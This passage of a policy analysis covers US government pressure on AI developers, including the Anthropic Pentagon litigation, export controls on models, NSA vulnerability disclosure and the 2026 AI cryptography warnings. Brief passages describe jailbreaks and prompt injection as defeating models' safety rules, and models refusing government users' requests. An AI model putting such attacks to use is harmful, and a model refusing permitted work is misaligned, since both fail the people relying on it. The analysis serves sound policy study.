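The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, was more sympathetic to the Pentagon from the start. In April it refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 act while it considered the case. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In the California case, Anthropic had unrebutted evidence that the government's measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

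On September 25 the D.C. Circuit voted 2–1 to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, relied partly on cases in which Claude's built-in restrictions had stopped it from doing what government users asked. He reasoned that Anthropic could enforce its contract terms by training the model, so the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a defense system using Claude might "fail to engage". He also held that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a chance to respond, and that the Pentagon had excluded it for refusing a contract term rather than for its views on AI policy.

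Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress wrote the act to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to cover an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor would have to accept the Defense Secretary's demands or risk being called a national security threat.

The courts conflict partly because the statutes differ. The 2018 act covers manipulation by "any person", while section 3252 covers only sabotage by an adversary. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the D.C. Circuit did not require a finding of malice and considered it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply altered updates. That is true of every developer that updates its own models, and the major developers all train theirs to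 refuse some requests. The Pentagon could therefore use the same reasoning against other developers.

Lin and Katsas disagreed over free speech for reasons the statutes don't explain. They considered the same dispute but reached different conclusions about why the Pentagon had acted. Lin was also judging much broader measures, including Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, which looked more like punishment than a choice of supplier.

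Both rulings stand for now, though the government was expected to appeal Lin's, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Winning in California does not free Anthropic from the other designation, and contractors that use Claude in Pentagon work still risk breaching their contracts.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. It argued that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The government opposed the request on November 18, telling the court that the case raised no broadly significant legal questions, according to Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks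 a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court does not appear to have decided on the request by early December.

### The export order of June 12

While both lawsuits were pending, the Commerce Department used a different power against Anthropic. On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company an is-informed letter about two models it had just released, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic needed a license before giving access to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees. Lutnick did not forbid Americans to use the models, but Anthropic disabled them for everyone, presumably because it could not reliably tell which users were foreign.

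The government did not publish the letter at the time, and accounts of its reasons differ. Anthropic said officials were concerned about reported ways of getting around the models' safeguards. It considered these workarounds minor and common to other companies' models. Reuters obtained the letter and reported, according to Kim (2026) in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*, that Lutnick's stated concern was that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models. The two explanations are compatible, since a foreign spy would probably need to get around the safeguards to misuse a model.

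Lutnick's legal basis was also unusual. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* reports that he cited a provision for interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. In the same section, Congress set up a process for several departments to identify such technologies after public comment. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to, according to S&P Global (2026). No court appears to have ruled on whether that review was required.

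Official letters and statements show how the controls ended. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick's second letter, from late June, which let a list of approved organizations and Anthropic's own foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. Lutnick also wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for these models, but he did not explain what that involved.

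On June 30 he withdrew the remaining controls. He explained that the department had evaluated the risk of "diversion", meaning the models reaching people who should not have them, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic announced that it would start restoring access the next day, in a post preserved by Willison (2026).

The commitment on releases may turn out to matter more than the 19 days without the models. Trump had promised in Executive Order 14409 that its testing program would not become a licensing requirement. Ten days later, his Commerce Secretary used another law to restrict Anthropic's products, and by the time the Secretary lifted the restrictions, the company had made promises about releases. Anthropic may have been willing to make those promises anyway, but it was not negotiating from a strong position.

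The NSA's part in the order is unknown. Kessler's testimony suggests that other agencies had no formal role, but NSA staff could still have given the Commerce Department information or advice.

### OpenAI's staggered release

OpenAI's case two weeks later involved no published order. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), citing an unnamed source, reports that two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked the company to limit GPT-5.6. It was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

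OpenAI confirmed the main facts in its June 26 announcement. It said it had shown the government its plans and what the models could do. "At their request", it was starting with a small group of partners whose participation it had shared with officials. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) describes tighter control than that wording suggests. OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month and knew it might have to stagger the release, but it had not expected the government to approve each customer or limit the launch to around 20 partners.

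Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described its own case as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. OpenAI also objected to the process becoming the "long-term default". No public evidence shows that officials threatened OpenAI, but its managers had just seen a competitor lose two products for all or most of 19 days because of a Commerce Department letter.

Neither office that made the request is part of the NSA. The NSA may have tested the model or advised the White House, but neither the government nor OpenAI has disclosed any such role.

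### Reports of rejected models

VandeHei reported that the NSA sometimes slows unreleased models. He also wrote on December 6 that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models", and he compared the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime.

VandeHei did not name the models or their developers, or explain what legal power officials had used. "Several" could include the three already known (Mythos 5, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6), but "rejected" suggests at least one model that the public has never heard of. He also attributed the rejections to the administration rather than to the NSA, so the agency may only test the models while someone in the White House or the Commerce Department decides.

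If the report is right, each rejection must rest on something other than Executive Order 14409, which gives officials no power to reject a model. A developer may have agreed to hold its model back, or Lutnick may have sent another private letter. No document published so far shows which happened.

### When a request becomes coercion

The Constitution lets officials persuade companies but limits how they can threaten them, at least when speech is at stake. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had sent book distributors notices about publications it thought unsuitable for young people. The commission could not ban a book, but it thanked distributors in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. Police officers then visited to ask what they had done in response. One distributor stopped selling the listed books. The Supreme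 Court held that this was unconstitutional censorship, even though nobody had issued an order.

The justices applied the same principle in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). The NRA alleged that New York's chief financial regulator had offered to overlook insurers' unrelated violations if they stopped doing business with gun groups. The Court unanimously allowed the case to proceed. To tell persuasion from coercion, judges weigh four factors, none decisive on its own: the official's words and tone, the official's power over the recipient, whether the recipient understood the message as a threat, and whether the message mentioned consequences.

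*Murthy v. Missouri*, a month later, made such claims harder to bring. Two states and several individuals had sued, claiming that federal officials pressed social media companies to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Court held that the plaintiffs lacked standing to seek an injunction because they had not shown that officials, rather than the platforms' own policies, had caused the removals and were likely to cause more. It did not decide whether the officials had coerced the companies.

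Suppose an NSA official phones a developer and asks it to delay a model for two weeks so that banks can fix their software. The official may describe the danger and argue forcefully for the delay. If the developer releases the model anyway and nothing happens, the call was persuasion. If the official added that the Commerce Department was considering a letter, the call would look much more like coercion. It could be coercive even if the official did not control the department, just as the Rhode Island commission could coerce without the power to prosecute.

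Even then, the developer might lose. These cases protect speech, and courts have not settled how far releasing an AI model counts as speech. Some appeals courts have given source code First Amendment protection, but a model's weights are numbers that no person wrote, and a developer that sells access to a model might not publish even the weights. The government would also argue that it wanted to delay a tool that breaks into computers, regardless of any opinions in the tool's output. In *Bantam Books* and *Vullo*, by contrast, officials objected to a message.

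A bank left off the list of early partners would have a weaker case than the developer. Under *Murthy*, it would have to show that the developer would have given it access if officials had not interfered, which would be hard to do without seeing the officials' private messages.

Anthropic's free-speech claim in California was stronger than either of these, because Trump and Hegseth had attacked the company's views in public posts. Lin cited *Vullo* in rejecting the government's argument that the dispute was only about a contract. She also observed that making a public example of a company works by deterring others, in this case presumably other AI companies and defense contractors. A developer that later gets a polite request may remember that example even if the official making the request never mentions it.

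### Is this a licensing system?

Groups that often disagree have concluded that the voluntary program is in effect a licensing system. On June 26, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the executive order had set up a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime", and cited both June cases as proof. The liberal Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* later called the framework voluntary "in name only".

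In a licensing system, a developer needs permission before it releases a model and expects a penalty for releasing one without it. The June cases fit this only in part. Anthropic needed a license, but the government imposed that requirement after the release, which makes it closer to a product recall. OpenAI waited for the government before its broad release, but no public evidence shows that it would have been penalized for refusing. VandeHei's report of rejected models would be the best evidence of licensing if someone could confirm the details.

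If a developer released a powerful model over an official objection and the government did nothing, the case for calling this a licensing system would be much weaker. That would be the most informative test, but no developer is publicly known to have tried it. Developers may all be afraid to, or they may generally agree with the officials about the risks.

The law offers less protection than it first appears to. A Just Security article on the executive order argued that officials could not lawfully create a mandatory permit system unless a statute authorized it, and that courts would quickly stop any attempt. This is probably true of a general permit, but the June 12 letter rested on an existing statute. Because almost every commercial model has foreign users, the Commerce Department could use that statute to block models one at a time without announcing a permit system.

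Companies can also come under pressure without any such letter. Ropes & Gray expects voluntary programs that most of an industry joins to become standards of care, and expects companies that stay out to face informal pressure. The firm also sees a problem for foreign developers, whose own governments may object to their submitting models to an American intelligence agency.

A formal license might even be better for companies, because they would probably know the criteria, get an answer by a deadline and have someone to appeal to. The Next Web (2026) cites a complaint by Microsoft's Brad Smith that the United States now regulates AI without clear, transparent rules, so companies have to negotiate case by case. Axios' *AI+ Government* calls the result a "shadow AI policy".

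Defenders of quiet cooperation reply that it suits an urgent danger. An agency usually needs months to write a formal rule and take public comments on it, while a model that can find flaws in widely used software may be days from release. Publicity could also help attackers. VandeHei compares the cooperation between officials and developers to a secret regulatory regime, but he ends by praising it as "smart, proactive thinking". It included a request to pause some research related to encryption. GPT-5.6 reached the public after two weeks of restrictions, and few formal licensing systems work that fast.

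This is a good argument for letting officials act before they explain themselves, but it is much less persuasive once the danger has passed. GPT-5.6 has been on general sale since July, and Lutnick lifted the controls on Anthropic's models before that, yet the government has still not explained in detail what it feared or why it changed its mind.

Companies also find it harder to defend their rights when negotiating is faster than going to court. Anthropic waited more than five months for Lin's final ruling on the Pentagon's measures, although a preliminary injunction protected it for most of that time. It got Mythos 5 and Fable 5 back on the market in 19 days by working with the Commerce Department. A developer whose best products are off the market has a strong reason to settle, and a settlement leaves later developers no ruling to rely on.

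## The conflict between fixing weaknesses and exploiting them

The NSA's hackers may want to keep a flaw secret when the agency's defenders would report it to the product's maker. A flaw the maker doesn't know about, called a zero-day, is one of the best ways into a foreign target.

Keeping a flaw secret can also help defenders. Suppose the NSA knows a way into the routers that a foreign intelligence service uses, and through them learns of a plan to steal an American developer's model weights. If the NSA reports the flaw, the router company issues a patch, the foreign service installs it, and the NSA loses this source of warnings. But American banks and hospitals may use the same routers. Until the flaw is fixed, these institutions are exposed to any criminal who finds it and to anyone who steals it from the NSA.

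This conflict was less of a problem when each country built its own cipher machines. Now spies, their targets and the public mostly use the same commercial products, so a government that leaves a weakness unfixed to exploit its targets usually leaves its own spies and the public exposed too.

### Four cases from the NSA's past

In 1977 the National Bureau of Standards adopted an IBM cipher as the Data Encryption Standard (DES). The NSA had worked on the design with IBM, and the final version had new substitution tables, the part that scrambles the data most thoroughly. Neither organization explained the tables, and many cryptographers suspected they hid a weakness.

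The tables turned out to make DES stronger. In 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, which recovers a key by comparing how a cipher scrambles pairs of slightly different messages. It worked well against several other ciphers but poorly against DES. Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, explained in 1994 that his team had known of the attack twenty years earlier and had built the tables to resist it. IBM had kept quiet after talking to the NSA, which also knew of the attack and did not want to reveal it. IBM's designers and a declassified NSA history differ on how much credit the agency deserves.

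According to the same history, the NSA also asked for a 48-bit key instead of a 64-bit one, and the two sides settled on 56 bits. Each bit removed halves the number of possible keys, so the compromise made DES 256 times easier to break by trying them all. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, broke DES this way in under three days with a machine that cost less than $250,000. The NSA had helped protect DES against an attack that others might discover, while leaving it vulnerable to a search of every key, which few others could afford in 1977.

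The second case looks much worse for the agency. Encryption needs random numbers, because anyone who can predict them can work out the keys. In 2006 NIST published a standard with four random-number generators, one of which, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA. It relies on an elliptic curve, a set of points with a rule for adding them. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but working backward from the result to find the number is practically impossible.

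The NSA supplied two fixed points, P and Q. In simplified form, the generator holds a secret number s. It computes sQ and releases most of the result's digits as its random output. It then computes sP and uses that to make the next secret number.

If whoever chose the points knows a number d for which P = dQ, that person can take some output, guess the few missing digits, and recover the point sQ. Multiplying sQ by d gives sP, which reveals the generator's next secret number. The person can then predict everything the generator produces from that point on, which nobody without d can do.

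In 2007, two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed that whoever chose the constants in Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator in a NIST standard, could know a secret number that would let them predict its output. NIST kept the generator. In September 2013, newspapers published documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, about an NSA program to influence commercial encryption standards, and the *New York Times* linked the program to Dual_EC_DRBG. NIST advised against using the generator that month and removed it from the standard in 2015. The NSA has not admitted to knowing the secret number, though its research director wrote in 2015 that the agency should have dropped the generator once outside researchers had shown that such a backdoor was possible.

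Someone else can also take over a backdoor of this kind. In 2012 intruders altered the code of firewalls made by Juniper, a network equipment company. The firewalls used the same generator, and the intruders replaced Q with a point of their own, which would have let them decrypt the firewalls' traffic. Juniper did not disclose the change until December 2015.

NIST changed how it worked with the NSA. In 2014, outside reviewers told NIST to employ enough cryptographers to judge the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. In 2016, NIST adopted written principles for developing standards, including openness about the NSA's contributions. It then chose its newest encryption standards by asking cryptographers around the world to submit designs and attack each other's. The process took ten years, and the White House's *Execution of the Migration to Post Quantum Cryptography* (2026) says it included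 thorough testing by outside experts.

EternalBlue was an NSA tool for exploiting a flaw in Microsoft Windows that the agency had found and kept secret. Former officials told the *Washington Post* that the NSA used it for more than five years. The agency warned Microsoft only after learning that someone had taken the tool, and Microsoft issued a patch in March 2017. A group called the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue a month later. In May, attackers used it to spread WannaCry, which locked the files on more than 200,000 computers and disrupted hospitals across England. The US government later blamed North Korea. Russian military hackers used EternalBlue again in June in the NotPetya attack, which caused roughly $10 billion in damage. Both attacks mostly hit computers whose owners had not installed the patch, but those owners would have had years to do so if the NSA had reported the flaw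 when it found it.

In the fourth case, the NSA now appears to have been innocent. In 2000 the US government adopted a set of elliptic curves for digital signatures. The NSA had generated some of them from "seeds", long numbers that it supplied without explaining their origin. Critics feared that it had tried many seeds until one produced a curve with a weakness that only the agency understood.

On October 16, 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* that one of its internal models had worked out where the curves' seeds came from in under half an hour. They came from an ordinary random-number generator started from the computer's clock. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer who had offered a bounty for the answer, reproduced the result. The finding makes a backdoor much less plausible but doesn't rule one out, because someone could in principle have rerun the generator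 until it gave a weak curve.

Outsiders were thus wrong to suspect the DES tables, probably wrong about the curves, and probably right about Dual_EC_DRBG. They had no reliable way to tell these cases apart at the time. The NSA's silence about the seeds reduced trust in the agency for a quarter of a century, though it apparently had nothing to protect.

### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to report a flaw or keep it secret. "Equities" are the interests that different agencies have in the decision. An internal version of the process dates from 2010, and the White House published the current charter on November 15, 2017, six months after WannaCry.

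1. An agency submits a flaw that is newly discovered and not publicly known. It identifies the affected products and recommends whether to disclose the flaw or keep it. The NSA runs the secretariat that receives the submissions.
2. The secretariat tells the other agencies, normally within one business day. Those with an interest have five business days to agree or object.
3. If they disagree, their experts have seven business days to find a compromise. Otherwise the case goes to the Equities Review Board.
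4. The board, which meets monthly, tries to reach consensus and takes a majority vote if it can't. An agency that objects to the result can appeal through the National Security Council.
5. If the decision is to disclose, an agency should tell the product's maker within seven business days where possible. If the decision is to keep the flaw, the board reconsiders it every year.

The board has members from ten departments and agencies: Defense, Homeland Security, Justice, State, Treasury, Energy, Commerce, OMB, the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The NSA takes part through the Defense Department. Civilian departments therefore have real influence on the board's decisions, and Commerce, the parent department of NIST and CAISI, has a vote.

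On the defensive side, members consider how widely people use the product, how much harm an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and whether users would install a patch. On the other side, they consider the flaw's value for intelligence or police work and whether the agencies can get the same information another way. They also consider the effects on American companies and relations with allies. The charter does not assign weights to these factors, so two boards could reach opposite decisions from the same facts.

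The exemptions are the part of the process that matters most for AI. The process does not cover poor configuration, misuse of features that work as designed, or products with no security. Nondisclosure agreements with companies or foreign partners can also restrict what the government may reveal. A government that buys a hacking tool on condition that it keeps the underlying flaw secret may therefore never be free to decide whether to disclose that flaw.

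The government has published few figures on how many flaws it discloses. In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its own earlier review, but it did not say how long it had used them first. A law passed in 2019 requires a yearly unclassified count. According to the first count made public, the government disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, including ten that it had decided to keep in earlier years. It did not reveal how many it was still keeping, so outsiders cannot calculate the share it discloses.

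GCHQ published an outline of Britain's equivalent process in November 2018. Experts from the intelligence agencies and the UK NCSC first try to agree on whether to disclose a flaw. Disputed cases go to a GCHQ equity board, whose chair usually comes from the UK NCSC, and the hardest can go to GCHQ's director and the foreign secretary. The default is to disclose, and the board reviews each flaw it keeps secret at least once a year. The process exempts flaws that an ally has already reviewed and flaws in software that its maker no longer supports.

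The British process is simpler, but it gives departments outside intelligence less say. GCHQ also does not appear to publish regular figures on its decisions.

### Does the process fit AI?

Both procedures are designed for flaws in a particular product that its maker can repair, but many weaknesses in AI models don't fit that description.

If a prompt gets a model to ignore its safety rules, the developer can train the model to refuse that prompt, but a reworded version may still work. The UK NCSC warned in December 2025 that prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document that a model reads, may never have a complete fix. Disclosing such a weakness to the developer is therefore less useful than disclosure usually is, but it still lets the developer add filters and lets customers restrict what the model can access.

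The same trick may work on models from a dozen companies, some of them Chinese. The NSA could tell American developers privately and keep using the trick against a Chinese military system. But a leak would become more likely with each developer it told. Developers of open-weight models also could not update the copies people had already downloaded. An official could also argue that a manipulative prompt only misuses a feature that works as designed, and so falls outside the American process.

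The number of flaws is another difficulty. In a November 2026 letter to Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, members of the Senate Commerce Committee (2026) cited serious, decades-old flaws that AI had uncovered in PHP, which runs millions of websites. Some governments and companies took their sites offline to install the fixes. The NSA published an advisory on October 21 urging people to patch.

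The Equities Review Board was not designed for this volume. If a model found 5,000 flaws in a year, the board would have more than 400 to consider at each monthly meeting, unless the agencies had settled most of them beforehand. Reporting all of them at once could overwhelm the volunteers who maintain much of the affected software. Attackers also study patches to find the flaws they fix, and the senators noted that organizations can take weeks or months to install a patch.

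Yet AI also weakens the case for keeping flaws secret. In 2017 Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND studied about 200 zero-days and estimated that outsiders find and publish roughly 6% of such flaws each year. At that rate, a flaw kept secret for five years has about a one-in-four chance of becoming public. If AI raised the yearly rate to 50%, the chance would be 97%. The 50% rate is only an illustration, but it is fairly clear that a secret flaw is less useful to an intelligence agency, and more dangerous to everyone else, when several companies' models could soon rediscover it.

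Testing creates a third problem, because the NSA may learn of flaws through a developer's unreleased model. If a flaw is in the model or the developer's own systems, the company would expect to hear about it. But a model that is good at hacking may also find a flaw in someone else's software during the test. Under the charter, the NSA should submit that flaw for review like any other. The confidentiality terms that Executive Order 14409 requires for testing could hinder that review if the NSA could not explain the flaw without revealing what the model had done.

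Developers could prevent this in the testing agreement. The agreement could require the NSA to report flaws in the model to its developer by a fixed deadline, and allow either side to report flaws in other companies' products. Without such terms, a rule meant to protect the developer's secrets could leave a bank's software unpatched. The testing framework is still secret, so it may already include these terms.

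### The review proposed in S. 4615

Section 710 of the U.S. Senate's intelligence bill for 2027 would require the NSA to examine some of these problems. It defines an AI security vulnerability as a weakness that a third party could exploit to subvert an AI system's privacy, integrity or availability, and lists poisoned training data, theft of the model, and attacks on "safety, alignment, or access control mechanisms". The definition would therefore cover a prompt that defeats a model's safety rules, but not a model that misbehaves without an attacker.

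The NSA's director would have 90 days after the bill became law to judge whether the existing process could handle AI flaws and to report to the congressional intelligence committees. The report would have to cover whether these flaws would produce too many notices to companies. If the director found the process inadequate and thought the flaws raised public-interest questions, the agency would have 30 more days to set up a way to review them.

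Within the same 90 days, the director would also have to brief the committees on how many ordinary software flaws AI has found, how those flaws affect the process, and whether faster discovery by outsiders changes the case for disclosure. The last question is the most useful because the answer could affect every flaw the government now keeps secret.

The weakness of section 710 is that it would let the NSA, which benefits from keeping flaws secret, decide whether the rules on keeping them secret need to change. The NSA's director would have to consult the CIA and the FBI, which have similar interests, but would consult CISA and the Commerce Department only if the director thought it appropriate. The section does not require a public version of the report. The Senate Intelligence Committee explained the section in two sentences and did not discuss this conflict. The bill has been on the Senate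 calendar since May 20, 2026, and does not appear to have become law.

### The encryption warning of 2026

While senators were considering that review, AI companies were bringing the NSA a much larger problem. Most internet security uses public-key cryptography, which relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set but very hard to solve, such as finding which two large prime numbers were multiplied to produce a given number. Researchers have known since the 1990s that a large enough quantum computer could solve these problems. Post-quantum cryptography replaces them with problems that should be hard for quantum computers too.

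The US government was already moving to the new methods. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14412, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*, which brought the deadline for federal agencies forward from 2035 to 2030. According to the House Republican Policy Committee (2026), OMB and the National Cyber Director coordinate the change, and NIST gives technical guidance with help from the NSA and CISA. The NSA's director reports each year on national security systems. On September 30 the NSA announced further measures for those systems, still citing only the threat from quantum computers.

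By then, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had begun reporting privately to the NSA and CAISI about code-breaking mathematics. VandeHei dates these reports to the summer. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

At some point before December, officials asked AI companies to limit their research on cryptography. Sabah's *NSA’dan OpenAI ve Anthropic’e şifreleme molası talebi* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause this research or keep it to small teams. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* adds that those teams were to coordinate closely with the agency. VandeHei attributes the request to the Trump administration more generally and could not establish whether every company complied. He reports that intelligence officials feared, among other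 things, that China could steal the work. The NSA did not immediately respond when the news agency AFP asked about the request, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026).

On November 30, Anthropic disclosed separate research describing a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of NIST's post-quantum standards. The research caused a good deal of confusion, but the attack is nowhere near practical. An IBM cryptographer quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* said that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall well short of what it needs.

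The NSA went public on December 2, sooner than the companies had expected, according to VandeHei. In its news release, quoted in DT Next's *American tech giants release rare joint statement*, the agency said AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect the security of some cryptography now in use. It called this, together with quantum computing, a "significant threat". In a joint statement the same day, ONCD, NSA and CISA said the advances were not "an immediate and widespread threat". The two descriptions can both be true if an attack is possible but still slow or expensive.

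The NSA also published instructions for national security systems and defense suppliers. iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration* lists six steps, starting with an inventory of where an organization uses cryptography. One of the quickest is to upgrade servers to TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol that secures web connections. TLS 1.3 supports hybrid methods, which combine a post-quantum algorithm with a conventional one so an attacker must break both. Other steps include reissuing digital certificates, and isolating and monitoring equipment that an organization cannot upgrade.

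The timetable for new purchases was already tight. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, explains that new equipment for national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from January 1, 2027. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports that the agency advises prioritizing the parts that check a device's built-in software, since owners may be unable to change them later. These rules don't bind private AI developers, but eight large technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, publicly supported the call to upgrade.

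On December 3, Britain confirmed that a real discovery was behind the warning. Ollie Whitehouse, the UK NCSC's chief technology officer, called it new and "valid" and said it concerned algorithms in current use, according to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*. He gave no details. He thought Britain's timetable was still sufficient, and the UK NCSC kept its target of January 1, 2031 for the most urgent work. The full change is due by 2035. Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that outside experts also urged calm and had seen no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

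On December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some internet cryptography while testing unreleased models. They said they had promptly told the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. According to the statement, the weaknesses did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were unrelated to Anthropic's November papers. The companies would not publish their methods or exactly when they had made the discoveries, and they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop such attacks.

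### A remedy without the details

The NSA and the companies told the public what to do without saying what was wrong. Withholding that information was more defensible here than it would be for an ordinary software flaw. No single company can patch a weakness in the algorithm's mathematics, so everyone who uses the algorithm has to switch to a replacement, which already exists. If the NSA and the companies had named the algorithm, a rival laboratory might have known what to analyze with its own models.

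But secrecy also makes it harder to decide what to replace first. Whitehouse said about 70% of British internet traffic already had post-quantum protection. That figure probably refers to the step in which two computers agree on a key, where the new methods have spread quickly. Digital signatures on websites and software updates have been slower to change, so the 70% is much less reassuring if the weakness is in signatures.

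Companies that had been briefed also wanted more information, according to Sabah. Some acted quickly on what they had. OpenAI and Anthropic brought their own upgrades forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, moved its deadline from 2029 to 2027. Its chief executive attributed the change to "new information" in a post quoted in WSOC-TV's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems*. A hospital deciding whether 2031 is soon enough might reasonably want to know what that information was.

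Delay is harmful even if nobody can use the weakness yet, because spies can copy encrypted messages now and read them when a method becomes available. The NSA says adversaries are already doing this. Upgrading protects only messages sent afterward. If the first reports came in the summer, organizations spent months sending data under encryption that the government had reason to doubt. Some of that time presumably went into checking the mathematics and preparing advice, and the June order had already told federal agencies to upgrade.

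The request to pause is harder to judge because both a defender and an intelligence agency hoping to exploit the weakness would want few people to know about a dangerous result. The defender would worry that a thief could use it against everyone. Confining the work to teams that coordinate with the NSA would also give the NSA the first look at new discoveries. The companies' statement replied by citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. AFP took this to mean that the companies were continuing their tests.

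The NSA deserves some credit for the warning, which pushed everyone, including its foreign targets, toward better encryption. But it had little chance of keeping the secret, because at least two companies had found weaknesses, a third was making progress, and foreign developers might soon do the same. The episode is weak evidence of what the agency would do with a flaw it alone had found.

The NSA may already have known about the new weaknesses. It knew about differential cryptanalysis for at least 16 years before Biham and Shamir published it, so a secret head start would not be unusual. No public evidence shows that the agency had one here, or that it has used the weaknesses against anyone. Outsiders also cannot tell which algorithms are affected, how much easier the attacks make them to break, or whether OpenAI and Anthropic found the same weaknesses.

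It is also unknown whether the Equities Review Board ever considered the matter. Under the charter, flaws in any cryptographic function that the NSA has approved go to the NSA, which must then submit them for review. The drafters seem to have had in mind flaws that the government finds itself, and officials may have decided that a discovery reported by companies fell outside the process. Even if the board voted, the yearly count would include the case only in a total.

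## Who checks the agencies now

If the Equities Review Board did consider the encryption discoveries, a few people outside the NSA's chain of command could find out, including members of the congressional intelligence committees. Congress set up most of the American checks after scandals over spying on Americans. These checks are strongest when an agency collects information about someone who hasn't agreed to it, but security work with an AI company usually begins with the company's agreement. Several overseers could examine that work, but few are required to, and they have published very little about it.

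### Congress

Federal law requires the president to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. The committees can question the NSA's director in secret, subpoena documents and cut funds, so in principle they can look into any help the agency gives a company. The armed services committees share this oversight because the NSA belongs to the Defense Department and the ordinary defense budget funds part of its protective work.

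In practice, the committees may not hear about a particular case unless they ask. The Pentagon must notify the armed services committees of certain sensitive cyber operations within 48 hours, but that requirement doesn't cover helping a company secure its servers. Hickok points out that Trump did not require even an unclassified summary for Congress of the model testing under Executive Order 14409.

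CISA answers to the homeland security committees, and CAISI to the committees that cover the Commerce Department. A developer could deal with three agencies about one model without any single committee seeing all of those dealings. The Senate Intelligence Committee has complained of a similar problem with space programs, where the separation between military and intelligence secrets hinders oversight. The NSA also does both military and intelligence work.

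The committees also have trouble tracking the agencies' finances. In July 2026 the House Intelligence Committee complained that agencies left a "significant" amount of their funding out of the budget documents they sent to Congress, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill*. Only one intelligence agency or office has ever received a clean financial audit. The NSA has admitted that its accounts do not meet federal standards and expects to fix this in fiscal 2028.

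The committees do most of this work in secret, so outsiders can rarely tell whether an inquiry was thorough or never happened. In its public report on the 2027 intelligence bill, the Senate committee asked for better sharing of threat information with AI companies but said little about how it would check what the NSA does with the information those companies provide.

### Inspectors general

The NSA's inspector general can audit any of the agency's programs, including the AI Security Center, even without evidence that anyone broke the law. The NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025) lists 14 audits, inspections and evaluations from April to September 2025. None of those it names is about help to private companies, though it describes one only as a review of "certain processes and practices". The office reported no interference from the NSA.

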